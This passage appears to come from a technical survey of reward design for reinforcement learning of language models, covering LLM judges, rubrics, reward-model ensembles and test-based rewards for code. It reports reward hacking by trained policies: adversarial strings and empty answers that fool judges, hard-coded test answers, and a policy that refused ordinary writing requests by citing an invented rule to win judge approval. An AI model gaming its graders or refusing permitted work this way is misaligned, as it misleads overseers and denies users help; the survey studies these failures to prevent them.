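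Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched for such responses automatically in *AdvJudge-Zero*. They had each judge model generate short strings at the point where a solution would go, and kept those that changed its verdict from no to yes. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, at least one string worked on more than 90% of the problems. This is a worst case, because each string replaced the entire response and one success among many tries was enough. When the researchers appended the strings to real but wrong solutions, the most vulnerable judge accepted 58%, while judges from the Qwen and Gemma families accepted at most 23%. The hardened judge from Zhao and colleagues was much more robust, with false-positive rates of 2% to 10% even in the worst-case test.

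Fine-tuning the judge Qwen3-30B on the discovered strings reduced its false-positive rate on strings found with other model families from 98% to 0.4%. The same fine-tuning left the rate for Omni-Judge, a specialised mathematics judge, at about 32%, slightly higher than before. Training Omni-Judge on equal amounts of nine types of string, instead of letting the common types dominate, reduced the rate to 10%.

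Li and colleagues then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on 500 mathematics problems, ten times with the original Qwen3-30B judge and ten times with the hardened one. Five runs with the original judge collapsed, which the researchers defined as producing 200 or more false positives among 8,000 responses. No runs with the hardened judge did. The mean number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and true accuracy rose from 15.4% to 19.0%. On a second dataset, three runs collapsed with the original judge and none with the hardened one. Most of the original judge's false positives were empty responses, which the hardened judge almost always rejected.

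That is good evidence that hardening can prevent a collapse, but two of the ten hardened runs on the first dataset still drifted towards very short answers. The policy was also very small, and the runs lasted only 500 steps. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with the original judge produced between 96 and 191 false positives per run, presumably because it could get more of its reward from correct answers.

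### What the criteria leave out

Hardening doesn't help when the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final policy from the GPT-OSS-120B medical run with its starting model. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its responses became 2.8 times as long.

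The likely explanation is that a rubric's author can easily list what a good answer should contain, but not all the ways it could go wrong. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on correctness or on avoiding something. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria that it satisfied fell slightly.

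The comparison without a rubric has its own bias, because its judges were prompted to count false claims and to prefer a short accurate answer to a long list with errors. No physicians checked the verdicts. But the policy's rising HealthBench score is weak evidence against the finding, because HealthBench also puts 76% of its weight on presence criteria and so has much of the same gap.

Adding penalties can help only if they target the mistakes the policy makes. Gunjal and colleagues found in an ablation that policies scored 37.2% on HealthBench both with and without model-written pitfall items. They suggest that a model has difficulty predicting which mistakes a policy will make. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in the rubrics before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead removes a random subset of criteria at each step. This gives the policy a less stable target to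 exploit, but it cannot add criteria the rubric lacks.

### When the stronger judge is fooled too

Mahmoud and colleagues could detect false credit because the panel was harder to fool than the training judge. Liu and colleagues found a case where the stronger judge also failed. They treated gpt-oss-120b's scores as the true scores and fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict them. All the policies over-optimised when trained with judges that scored immediately. Larger judges delayed this. Rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100 but did not prevent over-optimisation.

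Using judges that reasoned before judging, and that were trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, only appeared to solve the problem. The policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, with the fastest gains after 700 to 1,000 steps. But in all of the more than 100 outputs the researchers inspected from a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, the policy refused an ordinary writing request, cited an invented platform rule that banned it, and added a note praising the refusal. Several attempts to fix this by adding warnings to gpt-oss-120b's prompt failed. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred this policy's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the Arena-Hard benchmark.

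Raychev and colleagues rated policies with a reference model that answered immediately, and found that reward models that also answered immediately trained the higher-rated policies. Liu and colleagues later used a reference model that reasons before answering, and found that reward models that reason trained the higher-rated policies. In both experiments, the reward models that worked most like the reference produced the higher-rated policies, so the ratings may partly reflect weaknesses that the reward models share with the reference.

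### How long to train against a judge

The training judge's score doesn't show when to stop training. In all four of the main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, it peaked at or next to the last checkpoint. But with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the HealthBench score held until the end of training.

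Hacking can also appear late in a run that showed none early on. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge known biases by adding a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as certain words, blessings or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B on eight combinations of bias and dataset. Hacking appeared in six, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature was already common in good responses, because training then reinforced both together. Self-praise was associated with worse responses early in training, and hacking based on it took more than 450 steps to start on both datasets. The policy trained on medical prompts with the self-praise bias finished at 36.1% on HealthBench, compared with 42.8% before training and 47.4% for a run without the bias.

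These step counts depend on the model, the learning rate and the batch size, so a designer can't reuse them for a new run. The designer can instead save checkpoints during training, grade them with a stronger judge from a different model family, and keep the one that scores highest. *Rubric Dropout* does this grading every 20 steps, on prompts unlike the training ones.

Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a signal that needs no second judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers falls when the rubric is hidden. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing the rubric. Within each run, the signal had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the best checkpoint by this signal was always within 100 steps of the best by the panel's score. They trained only once per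 setting, so the signal's reliability across repeated runs is unknown.

Both methods use the rubric as written, so they can miss the effects of missing criteria. To detect these effects, the designer has to compare checkpoints with the starting model without using the rubric, and have people read some of the outputs. If the starting model is preferred, the rubric needs repair before training continues. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel's rubric score peaked near the final checkpoint, but the same panel models preferred the starting model when they judged without the rubric.

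## Ensembles and other restraints on a learned reward

Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three models to find where a single training judge had given false credit. A designer can also use several models in the reward itself, so that a response has to score well with most or all of them. This helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

### Combining several scores

An ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same response. With r₁ to r_k for the scores of k members, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining them:

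$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i, \qquad R_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{pen}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

With the mean, one badly mistaken member can raise the reward. The minimum prevents this as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response, but it also gives a low reward to good responses that a single member underrates. R_pen subtracts a coefficient λ times the variance of the scores, which measures how much the members disagree. Invented scores from five members show the difference, with λ at 0.5.

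| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean less penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| B: poor, but fools one member | 1, 1, 1, 1, 7 | 2.2 | 1 | −0.7 |
| C: poor, but fools every member | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 |

The mean ranks B above A, and the other two rules correct this. All three rank C first.

The members' scores also need a common zero point. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences, so adding a constant to all of a member's scores for a prompt doesn't change the loss. The minimum may then come from the member with the lowest constant. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

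### Members that differ only in fine-tuning

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters in place of people. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their proxy reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, differing only in the random seed for fine-tuning, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. Because human annotators often disagree, the researchers also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped.

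In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models ended about 30% above the average single model with clean labels and about 75% above it with noisy ones. Ensembles that used the minimum score or a variance penalty showed no over-optimisation in either case, but those that used the mean score did over-optimise with noisy labels.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without notably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final performance considerably. During training on noisy labels, disagreement between the ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on the mean but only 20% with the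 variance penalty, so the policy trained on the mean was probably finding responses like B. Ensembles of four members did about as well as ensembles of five.

### Members that differ in pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether ensembles with more varied members would do better. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which also changed the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that are consistent with the source. The first two used human preference labels instead of labels from a gold model.

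All 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out data, but they diverged when they picked the best of many responses. Two models from different pretraining runs chose different winners out of 16 responses more than half the time. For the Reddit summaries, a single 3-billion-parameter reward model picked summaries that beat those of the starting policy 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%. The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may have missed errors it shared with them. PaLM 2, which had not been trained on that data, found more reward hacking when it judged the policies trained with reinforcement learning.

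The choice of rule mattered less than in the experiments with a gold model. The mean usually performed best or close to it, subtracting the standard deviation gave similar results, and the minimum was generally worse.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for behaviour that the ensemble had failed to prevent, and found several cases:

- In the assistant task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the training data contained lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about 50% of the policy's responses did.
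- The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the post.
- In the consistency task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that claims less has fewer chances to be wrong.

The members of these ensembles rewarded the same habits even though they were pretrained with different seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that members' scores differ mainly on responses near the boundary between good and bad in their training data. Far from that data, the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

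### Why shared errors set the limit

Suppose each member's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two members have correlation c. The error of the mean then has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{k}\right)$$

With c = 0.4, five members leave 0.4 + 0.6/5 = 52% of the variance of a single model. Twenty members leave 43%, and no number of members leaves less than 40%. The same formula gives the number of independent members that would be equally useful:

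$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}$$

Here five members are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and the most that any number of members can reach is 1/c = 2.5.

Using models from different companies doesn't necessarily lower c by much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 items to nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and was scored against the majority label from 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

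All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same label, that label was correct only 90.9% of the time. People also disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the judges' shared errors may be defensible readings. But Kohli found about the same number of effective votes, 2.0, in a test where judges picked the better of two responses, which is closer to what a reward model does. Statistical methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct labels.

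A penalty for disagreement can't remove shared errors either. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each member's error into a part s that all members share and a part u_i of its own. If these parts are independent, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(s) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{k}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{k-1}{k}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

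Disagreement depends only on the members' own errors, which averaging already reduces. No statistic computed from the scores can separate the shared error s from true quality. Each score is the true quality plus s plus u_i, so a response with a quality of 1 and a shared error of 2 gets the same scores as one with a quality of 3 and no shared error. Distinguishing C from a response that deserves its score takes evidence from outside the ensemble, such as an answer key or human review of a sample.

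Even a reduced error matters under optimisation. If errors are at most about as heavy-tailed as a normal distribution, the highest score among K responses overstates that response's quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v is the error variance of the ensemble mean. This bound excludes any error that is the same for every response to a prompt, since it doesn't affect which one is chosen. With five members and c = 0.4, the bound is 72% of that for a single model. Searching more responses can cancel that benefit, because the ensemble's bound at about 780 responses equals a single model's at 32.

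Afrin and Shihab also tested ensembles on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. A 360-million-parameter model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and up to five learned evaluators chose among them. At least one solution was correct for 37% of the 120 test problems, but the mean of five evaluators picked a correct one for only 10%. Across several search budgets, five evaluators did better than one by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. No other rule was reliably better than the mean. The alternatives included the minimum, a penalty for disagreement, and *CARE* (2026), which tries to separate true quality from shared influences such as verbosity. With so few correct solutions, the test could have missed modest differences between the rules. It also selected among finished solutions and didn't train a policy on the scores. A similar test on Python problems gave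 no usable result, because the model that wrote the programs solved none of them.

### Keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate

Other restraints also limit how much the policy can gain from a reward model's errors, but they don't combine several scores. The evidence for them comes from chat requests and summaries rather than reasoning or code, as does the evidence from Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues.

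A KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, but the reward model may be accurate on some distant responses and wrong on some nearby ones. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, instead keep the policy's responses similar to those in the reward model's training data. Their reward model has a second output layer, trained to predict the next token of the responses in that data. A token counts as supported if this layer gives it a probability above zero, or in practice above some cutoff, since the usual output layer never gives exactly zero. The method teaches the policy to avoid unsupported tokens by lowering PPO's estimate of future reward to the minimum after each one, and it leaves the other estimates unchanged.

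The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons between supported responses, but on only 58.1% of those between unsupported ones. In training runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy and proxies of three sizes, the gold reward kept rising under this method, while most of the alternatives, including ensembles of four models, over-optimised. The method also remained stable at KL distances where a KL penalty failed. However, it penalises a good response as much as a bad one if the wording is unlike the training data. This could be a problem in reasoning, where the policy may need to find solutions that nobody included in the preference data.

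Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work with the advantages instead. Their method reduces the influence of any response whose advantage would change sign after a small change to the reward model. They consider changes to the final scoring layer, which multiplies a vector of features h_j for response j by a vector of weights. The smallest change in those weights that flips the sign has size

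$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}$$

where A_j is the advantage, without division by the standard deviation, and h̄ is the average feature vector of the group. The method multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of +0.6, but their features lie at distances of 2 and 6 from the group average. Their values of Δ are 0.3 and 0.1. With ε at 0.15, the multipliers are +0.5 and −0.5, so training reinforces the typical response at half strength and makes the unusual one less likely. The method sets ε from each batch so that a chosen share of responses gets a negative multiplier.

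Ono and colleagues compared this method with plain Dr. GRPO, with an ensemble that used the variance penalty, and with the method of Dai and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a gold model preferred the policy's response to a human-written reference.

| Task and policy | Before training | Plain Dr. GRPO | Ensemble of three | Supported tokens | Robust signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
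| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 91.2 |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 48.6 |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 50.8 |

Plain training made both chat policies worse than before training. The robust-sign method, which added almost no computation, was the only one in the table that clearly improved the smaller policy. The ensemble did worse than plain training on every summary task. Its three members were smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size comparable, so this is mainly evidence against splitting a fixed number of parameters into an ensemble. Keeping to supported tokens gave the best result in one setting and did worse than plain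 training in two.

Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by its win rate under the gold model, so a designer without such a model might not match these results. The robust-sign method still needed a KL penalty, and its gold reward collapsed as it did under plain training when the penalty was very weak. A robust sign can still be wrong. If a reward model gives long answers much higher rewards, a small change to its weights won't flip the sign of the advantage for a long, poor answer, so that answer keeps most of its influence on training.

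### Changing the reward model itself

An ensemble has to run every member on every rollout. Merging avoids this by averaging the weights of several networks into one. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, start with a single language model and copy each of its feed-forward layers, which hold much of the network's capacity, into eight "experts". One expert processes every token, and a learned router picks a few of the other seven for each token. After training on preferences, the researchers merge the experts in each layer into one:

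$$\Theta = 0.75\,\Theta_0 + \sum_{e=1}^{7} g_e\,\Theta_e, \qquad \sum_{e=1}^{7} g_e = 0.25$$

Θ₀ holds the weights of the always-active expert, and the method fits the other experts' shares g_e on 1,000 preference pairs. The merged model scores responses as fast as an ordinary reward model, while an ensemble of four took 4.04 times as long. Training takes about twice as long as for a single model, compared with four times as long for the ensemble.

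Fu and Xue trained a 1.1-billion-parameter policy against the best merged model and used GPT-4.1 nano to compare its responses with those of other policies. The policy won 36.4% of comparisons with one trained against an ordinary reward model and lost 21.3%. It won 22.0% of comparisons with one trained against the mean of four reward models and lost 17.6%. A version with fewer active experts during training lost to the policy trained against the mean more often than it won. Merging therefore seems to match a small ensemble while needing much less computation to run, but it didn't end over-optimisation, because the gold reward still fell after its peak. The ordinary reward model was a weak baseline, with a below-chance accuracy of 44.6% on one set of human preferences.

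All these reward models stay fixed while the policy changes. Razin and colleagues found that a reward model ranks a policy's responses more accurately after training on responses from that policy, but new human labels are expensive. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model without them. R2M adds an attention layer that gives the reward model access to the policy's final-layer activations for each response. After each policy update, R2M treats the highest-reward and lowest-reward responses in each group as a preferred and a rejected response, and trains only the attention layer and the scoring layer on these pairs. A second loss term widens the gaps between scores, which tend to shrink as the policy's responses become more alike.

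With GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, R2M raised the length-corrected win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 29.5% to 35.6%. Updating only the scoring layer, without the activations, gave 32.0%. On Reddit summaries, with a different policy, R2M raised the win rate from 75.2% to 81.0%. In runs with RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO, replacing the activations with random noise lowered the AlpacaEval result from 34.5% to 25.4%, worse than without R2M. The activations therefore seem to carry useful information about quality.

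However, R2M's new training pairs come from the reward model's own scores. If a response scores highest in its group because the reward model fails to penalize a flaw in it, the update treats that response as preferred and can strengthen the error. Occasional human labels on the policy's current responses could help the update correct such errors.

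## Choosing the reward for code: tests, static checks or a learned model

Most programming tasks don't need a learned reward model, with the errors it brings, because a computer can run each program and check what it does. This works best when good tests exist and run quickly. Many coding tasks lack such tests, so designers have also tried rewards that can be computed without running the program.

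### From a test run to a reward

The harness, the software that runs the tests, first extracts the program from the policy's response. It then runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment with time and memory limits, so that a faulty program can't damage the machine or run forever. Each test either supplies an input and compares the output with the expected one, or evaluates an assertion such as fib(10) == 55. *ExecuCritic* (2026) writes the reward as E(x, y), which is 1 if program y passes every hidden test for prompt x, and 0 otherwise.

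Generated programs can also break the test harness. *RLTF* (2023) describes a problem in the public code for APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems with about 21 tests each. When a generated program caused a segmentation fault, a crash that Python's error handling can't catch, the main process froze. Running each test in a separate process fixed this.

The tests should also stay out of the prompt. In MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems, the prompt includes the three assertions that the harness checks. According to *RLTF*, this occasionally encourages models to hard-code the expected answers with an if-expression, as program B did in the Fibonacci example.

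### Credit for partly correct programs

All-or-nothing scoring gives no update when every program in a group fails. Partial credit ranks the failed programs, but the ranking depends on the scoring rule. The table scores three wrong programs on ten tests under several rules. The staged rule comes from *SecureCodeRL* (2026), the two rules that stop at the first failure from *RefineRL* (2026), and the rule based on the type of failure from *CodeRL* (2022).

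| Rule | Fails only the fifth test | Passes only the first test | Crashes on every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of tests passed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Share passed before the first failure | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The same share, squared | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Staged credit | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.2 |
| Type of failure (full pass: +1) | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 |

Squaring the share reduces the reward for passing easy early tests and increases it for getting through the later ones. It also makes the order of the tests matter, since the first program would get 0.81 instead of 0.16 if its one failure came last. Staged credit gives 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error and 0.6 for printing anything, and only the remaining 0.4 depends on the tests. It suits a policy that often produces no working program, but the policy can earn most of the reward without solving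 anything.

*RLTF* sets the reward to −0.3 plus 1.3 times the share of tests passed. In GRPO this would give the same advantages as using the share alone, because subtracting the group mean removes the −0.3 and dividing by the standard deviation removes the 1.3.

That division can also make a little partial credit count as much as a full solution. Suppose a problem asks for a yes-or-no answer and half its tests expect "NO". A program that always prints "NO" passes half of them. If the other three programs in its group pass none, the rewards are 0.5, 0, 0, 0, and the program that prints "NO" gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a lone correct program would get under all-or-nothing scoring.

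*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared a reward equal to the share of tests passed with one given only when every test passes. Partial credit sped up early training. At convergence, it was slightly better on pass@1 (the share of problems solved in one attempt) but worse on pass@k for larger k (the share solved at least once in k attempts). With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the two rewards led to different outcomes on only 97 training tasks. Partial credit therefore seems useful early in training, but it didn't help the policy solve more problems in the end.

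### How tests became the standard reward

Before researchers used tests as rewards, code models mostly learned by imitating human solutions. *CodeRL* cites several studies that found very low correlation between a program's textual similarity to a reference solution and whether the program works. It used test outcomes rather than similarity as the reward when fine-tuning CodeT5, a model with 770 million parameters. A second network, the critic, learned to predict whether a program would fail to compile, crash, fail a test or pass. The tests set the reward for the whole program, and the critic's predictions determined how much each token contributed to the update.

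*Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combined compiler feedback with a measure of how similar the program was to a reference program in syntax and meaning. *RLTF* generated new programs throughout training, unlike the earlier methods, which it describes as offline. Using the same 770-million-parameter model, RLTF solved 1.45% of APPS problems on the first attempt, and CodeRL solved 1.30%.

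*DeepSeek-R1* applied a much simpler test-based reward to a far larger model. The model reached a rating of 2,029 on the competitive programming site Codeforces, above 96.3% of human participants. DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for reasoning because they are "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning", and because retraining them would have taken substantial computation and complicated training.

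Tests avoid these problems because they check what a program does, so a wrong program can't earn reward by looking tidy or having confident comments. They need no preference data. They also don't become less accurate as the policy's style changes, since fib(10) is 55 however the policy writes the function. (A fixed test suite can still have gaps, and the policy may find more of them as training continues.)

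Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the same reason in the journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, and refer to a supplement for an example of reward hacking. The corresponding appendix in the preprint plots reward rising while performance on Codeforces falls. However, that reward came from the helpfulness model, which DeepSeek had trained on preferences about non-reasoning requests. The plot shows that optimising for helpfulness can damage coding ability, but it provides little evidence about a reward model trained to judge programs.

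### The case for a learned reward

DeepSeek had reached the opposite conclusion for code seven months before it released R1. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) points out that some prompts have too few tests to cover everything the program should do, so a reward of 0 or 1 from those tests can be noisy. DeepSeek therefore trained a reward model on the test results and used its scores in GRPO. On two in-house sets of LeetCode problems, training on these scores clearly outperformed training on the raw test results, and DeepSeek used the reward model in all its later experiments for that release.

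A reward model trained on noisy test results can be more accurate than the results themselves. Program B passes its three weak tests by hard-coding the answers, but programs that do this fail the tests on most other problems. A model trained on all these results could learn to give such programs a low score even when they pass.

Both of DeepSeek's conclusions could be right. The best choice probably depends on the quality of the tests and the length of training, because a weak test suite is noisy from the start, while a reward model becomes less reliable as training moves the policy away from the programs the reward model was trained on. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) notes that R1 relied on curated public datasets, while tests written by a model inevitably contain errors. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's result is therefore most relevant to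 designers who have weak tests and can't improve them.

Tests can also be slow. Guo and colleagues say they did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because each evaluation took so long. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, and DeepSeek-V3 solved 42.0%. On Codeforces, R1 had a rating of 2,029 and V3 had a rating of 1,134.

Finally, two programs can pass the same tests and differ greatly in quality. *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) gives an example with two Fibonacci programs that would both get the full reward. A simple recursive version, for instance, makes 177 function calls to compute fib(10) and finishes instantly. For fib(50), it would need about 41 billion calls, while a loop would need about 50 steps. A test for fib(50) with a time limit would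 catch this, but such tests can't check whether another programmer will find the code easy to read.

### Static checks

A static checker looks for errors, such as an undefined variable, without running the program. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, compared static checking with four other rewards: the right output format, valid syntax, similarity to a reference program, and execution. They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO on the hard part of a public dataset. Two write programs from left to right. The other two, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, are diffusion models, which produce a whole draft and refine it over several passes.

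The table shows the average first-attempt accuracy over the study's five test sets, in percent.

| Model | Before training | Syntax | Similarity | Static check | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 71.1 | 71.4 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 72.6 |
| Seed-Coder | 70.7 | 70.5 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| DiffuCoder | 53.9 | 45.0 | 53.2 | 55.5 | 52.2 |
| Dream-Coder | 58.8 | 58.6 | 57.3 | 61.4 | 59.4 |

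Static checking was a better reward than execution for three of the four models, but the difference for Seed-Coder was negligible. On HumanEval, one of the five test sets, Seed-Coder solved only one more of the 164 problems when trained with static checking. The advantage was clearer for the diffusion models, although execution did better on some test sets. For Qwen2.5-Coder, execution was the better reward, and static checking lowered the average score.

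The hard training problems also favoured the alternatives, because execution gives little signal when few programs pass all the tests. A static check can still rank failing programs, but it can't detect a wrong algorithm. It would accept program B, which is valid Python.

Static checking is faster than execution. Ouyang and colleagues found that execution nearly doubled training time for the two left-to-right models, and that static checking cut training time by up to half. Adding several rewards together was risky. DiffuCoder's score on HumanEval fell from 65.2% to 47.6% when they combined the format and execution rewards. Introducing the rewards in stages, and moving on only when the policy did well enough on the current one, avoided most of this drop, and the best staged run scored 64.6%.

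### Learned code verifiers

A learned code verifier predicts whether a program works without running it. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, studied how to train one. They collected programs for competitive programming problems, ran them to see which were correct, and grouped them into lists of two to five, each with exactly one fully correct program. The verifier had to pick that program. In the easy lists, the wrong programs passed fewer than half of the tests. In the hard lists, the best wrong program passed 70% to 90%.

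Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained verifiers with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and removed parts of the full training method one at a time. The small verifiers depended most on training on their own freshly generated answers, while the 14-billion-parameter verifiers depended most on reasoning before they answered, especially on the hard lists. At that size, DPO with reasoning was competitive with GRPO and used less than a fifth of the compute, but GRPO was still better for achieving the highest accuracy on programs from stronger models or programs altered to mislead the verifier.

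These results show how to build a better verifier, but not whether it would stay reliable as a training reward. Venkatkrishna and colleagues measured how well each verifier ranked a list of programs, as a proxy for training a policy against it. They defend this choice by arguing that policy training is expensive and its outcome depends on much besides the reward. But Razin and colleagues found that a policy trained slowly even with a perfectly accurate reward model, so good rankings aren't enough. Venkatkrishna and colleagues also note that edits that don't change a program's behaviour easily mislead most existing code verifiers.

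*ExecuCritic* tries to keep a verifier accurate by training it on the policy's latest programs. The verifier writes a critique and a score between 0 and 1. It shares a frozen base model with the policy, and each has its own small set of trainable weights. The method still runs the tests, so the verifier supplements them but doesn't save the work of running them.

### Agreement when there are no tests

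Even without an expected output, a designer can run several programs on the same input and see which agree. In *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the policy write test inputs from the problem statement, then ran a group of its programs on them. They scored each program by the share of inputs on which it gave the group's most common output.

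Low agreement was a reliable sign of a wrong program. With Qwen3-4B, 92% of programs that scored 0.5 or less failed the hidden tests. However, 44% of the programs that agreed with the majority on every input also failed, and 52% did with Qwen3-8B. Programs from the same model often have the same bug, and the generated inputs may not expose it.

Plain GRPO on this score raised Qwen3-4B's pass@1 on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, from 26.0% to 27.8%, but lowered pass@16 from 34.4% to 30.9%. Xu and colleagues then dropped the top half of each group from the update, so training mostly discouraged programs with low agreement and never rewarded the majority for agreeing. They also limited how random the policy's output could become. With these changes, pass@1 rose to 36.7% and pass@16 to 46.3%, compared with 33.8% and 35.4% when GRPO used the problems' few public tests as the reward.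 The policy was trained on the test problems themselves, without their answers, but it also improved on three other sets of problems.

### Fixing bugs in a whole repository

When a policy fixes a bug in a large codebase, the harness has to set up the project with its dependencies before it can run any tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, describes several ways to reduce or avoid this work. SWE-RL rewards similarity to the gold patch, the task's reference fix. R2E-Gym combines tests with verifiers that don't run the code, and DeepSWE trains on test results but uses a learned verifier to choose among finished patches.

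Measuring similarity to the gold patch takes little compute, but it penalises a correct fix that takes a different approach and can give a high reward to a patch that copies the gold patch except for one wrong condition. Using a learned verifier only to choose among finished patches is safer than using it as a reward, because the policy can't adapt to the verifier's mistakes. Masud and colleagues recommend execution as the main reward whenever the repository has tests, supplemented by the signals that take less compute.

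### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

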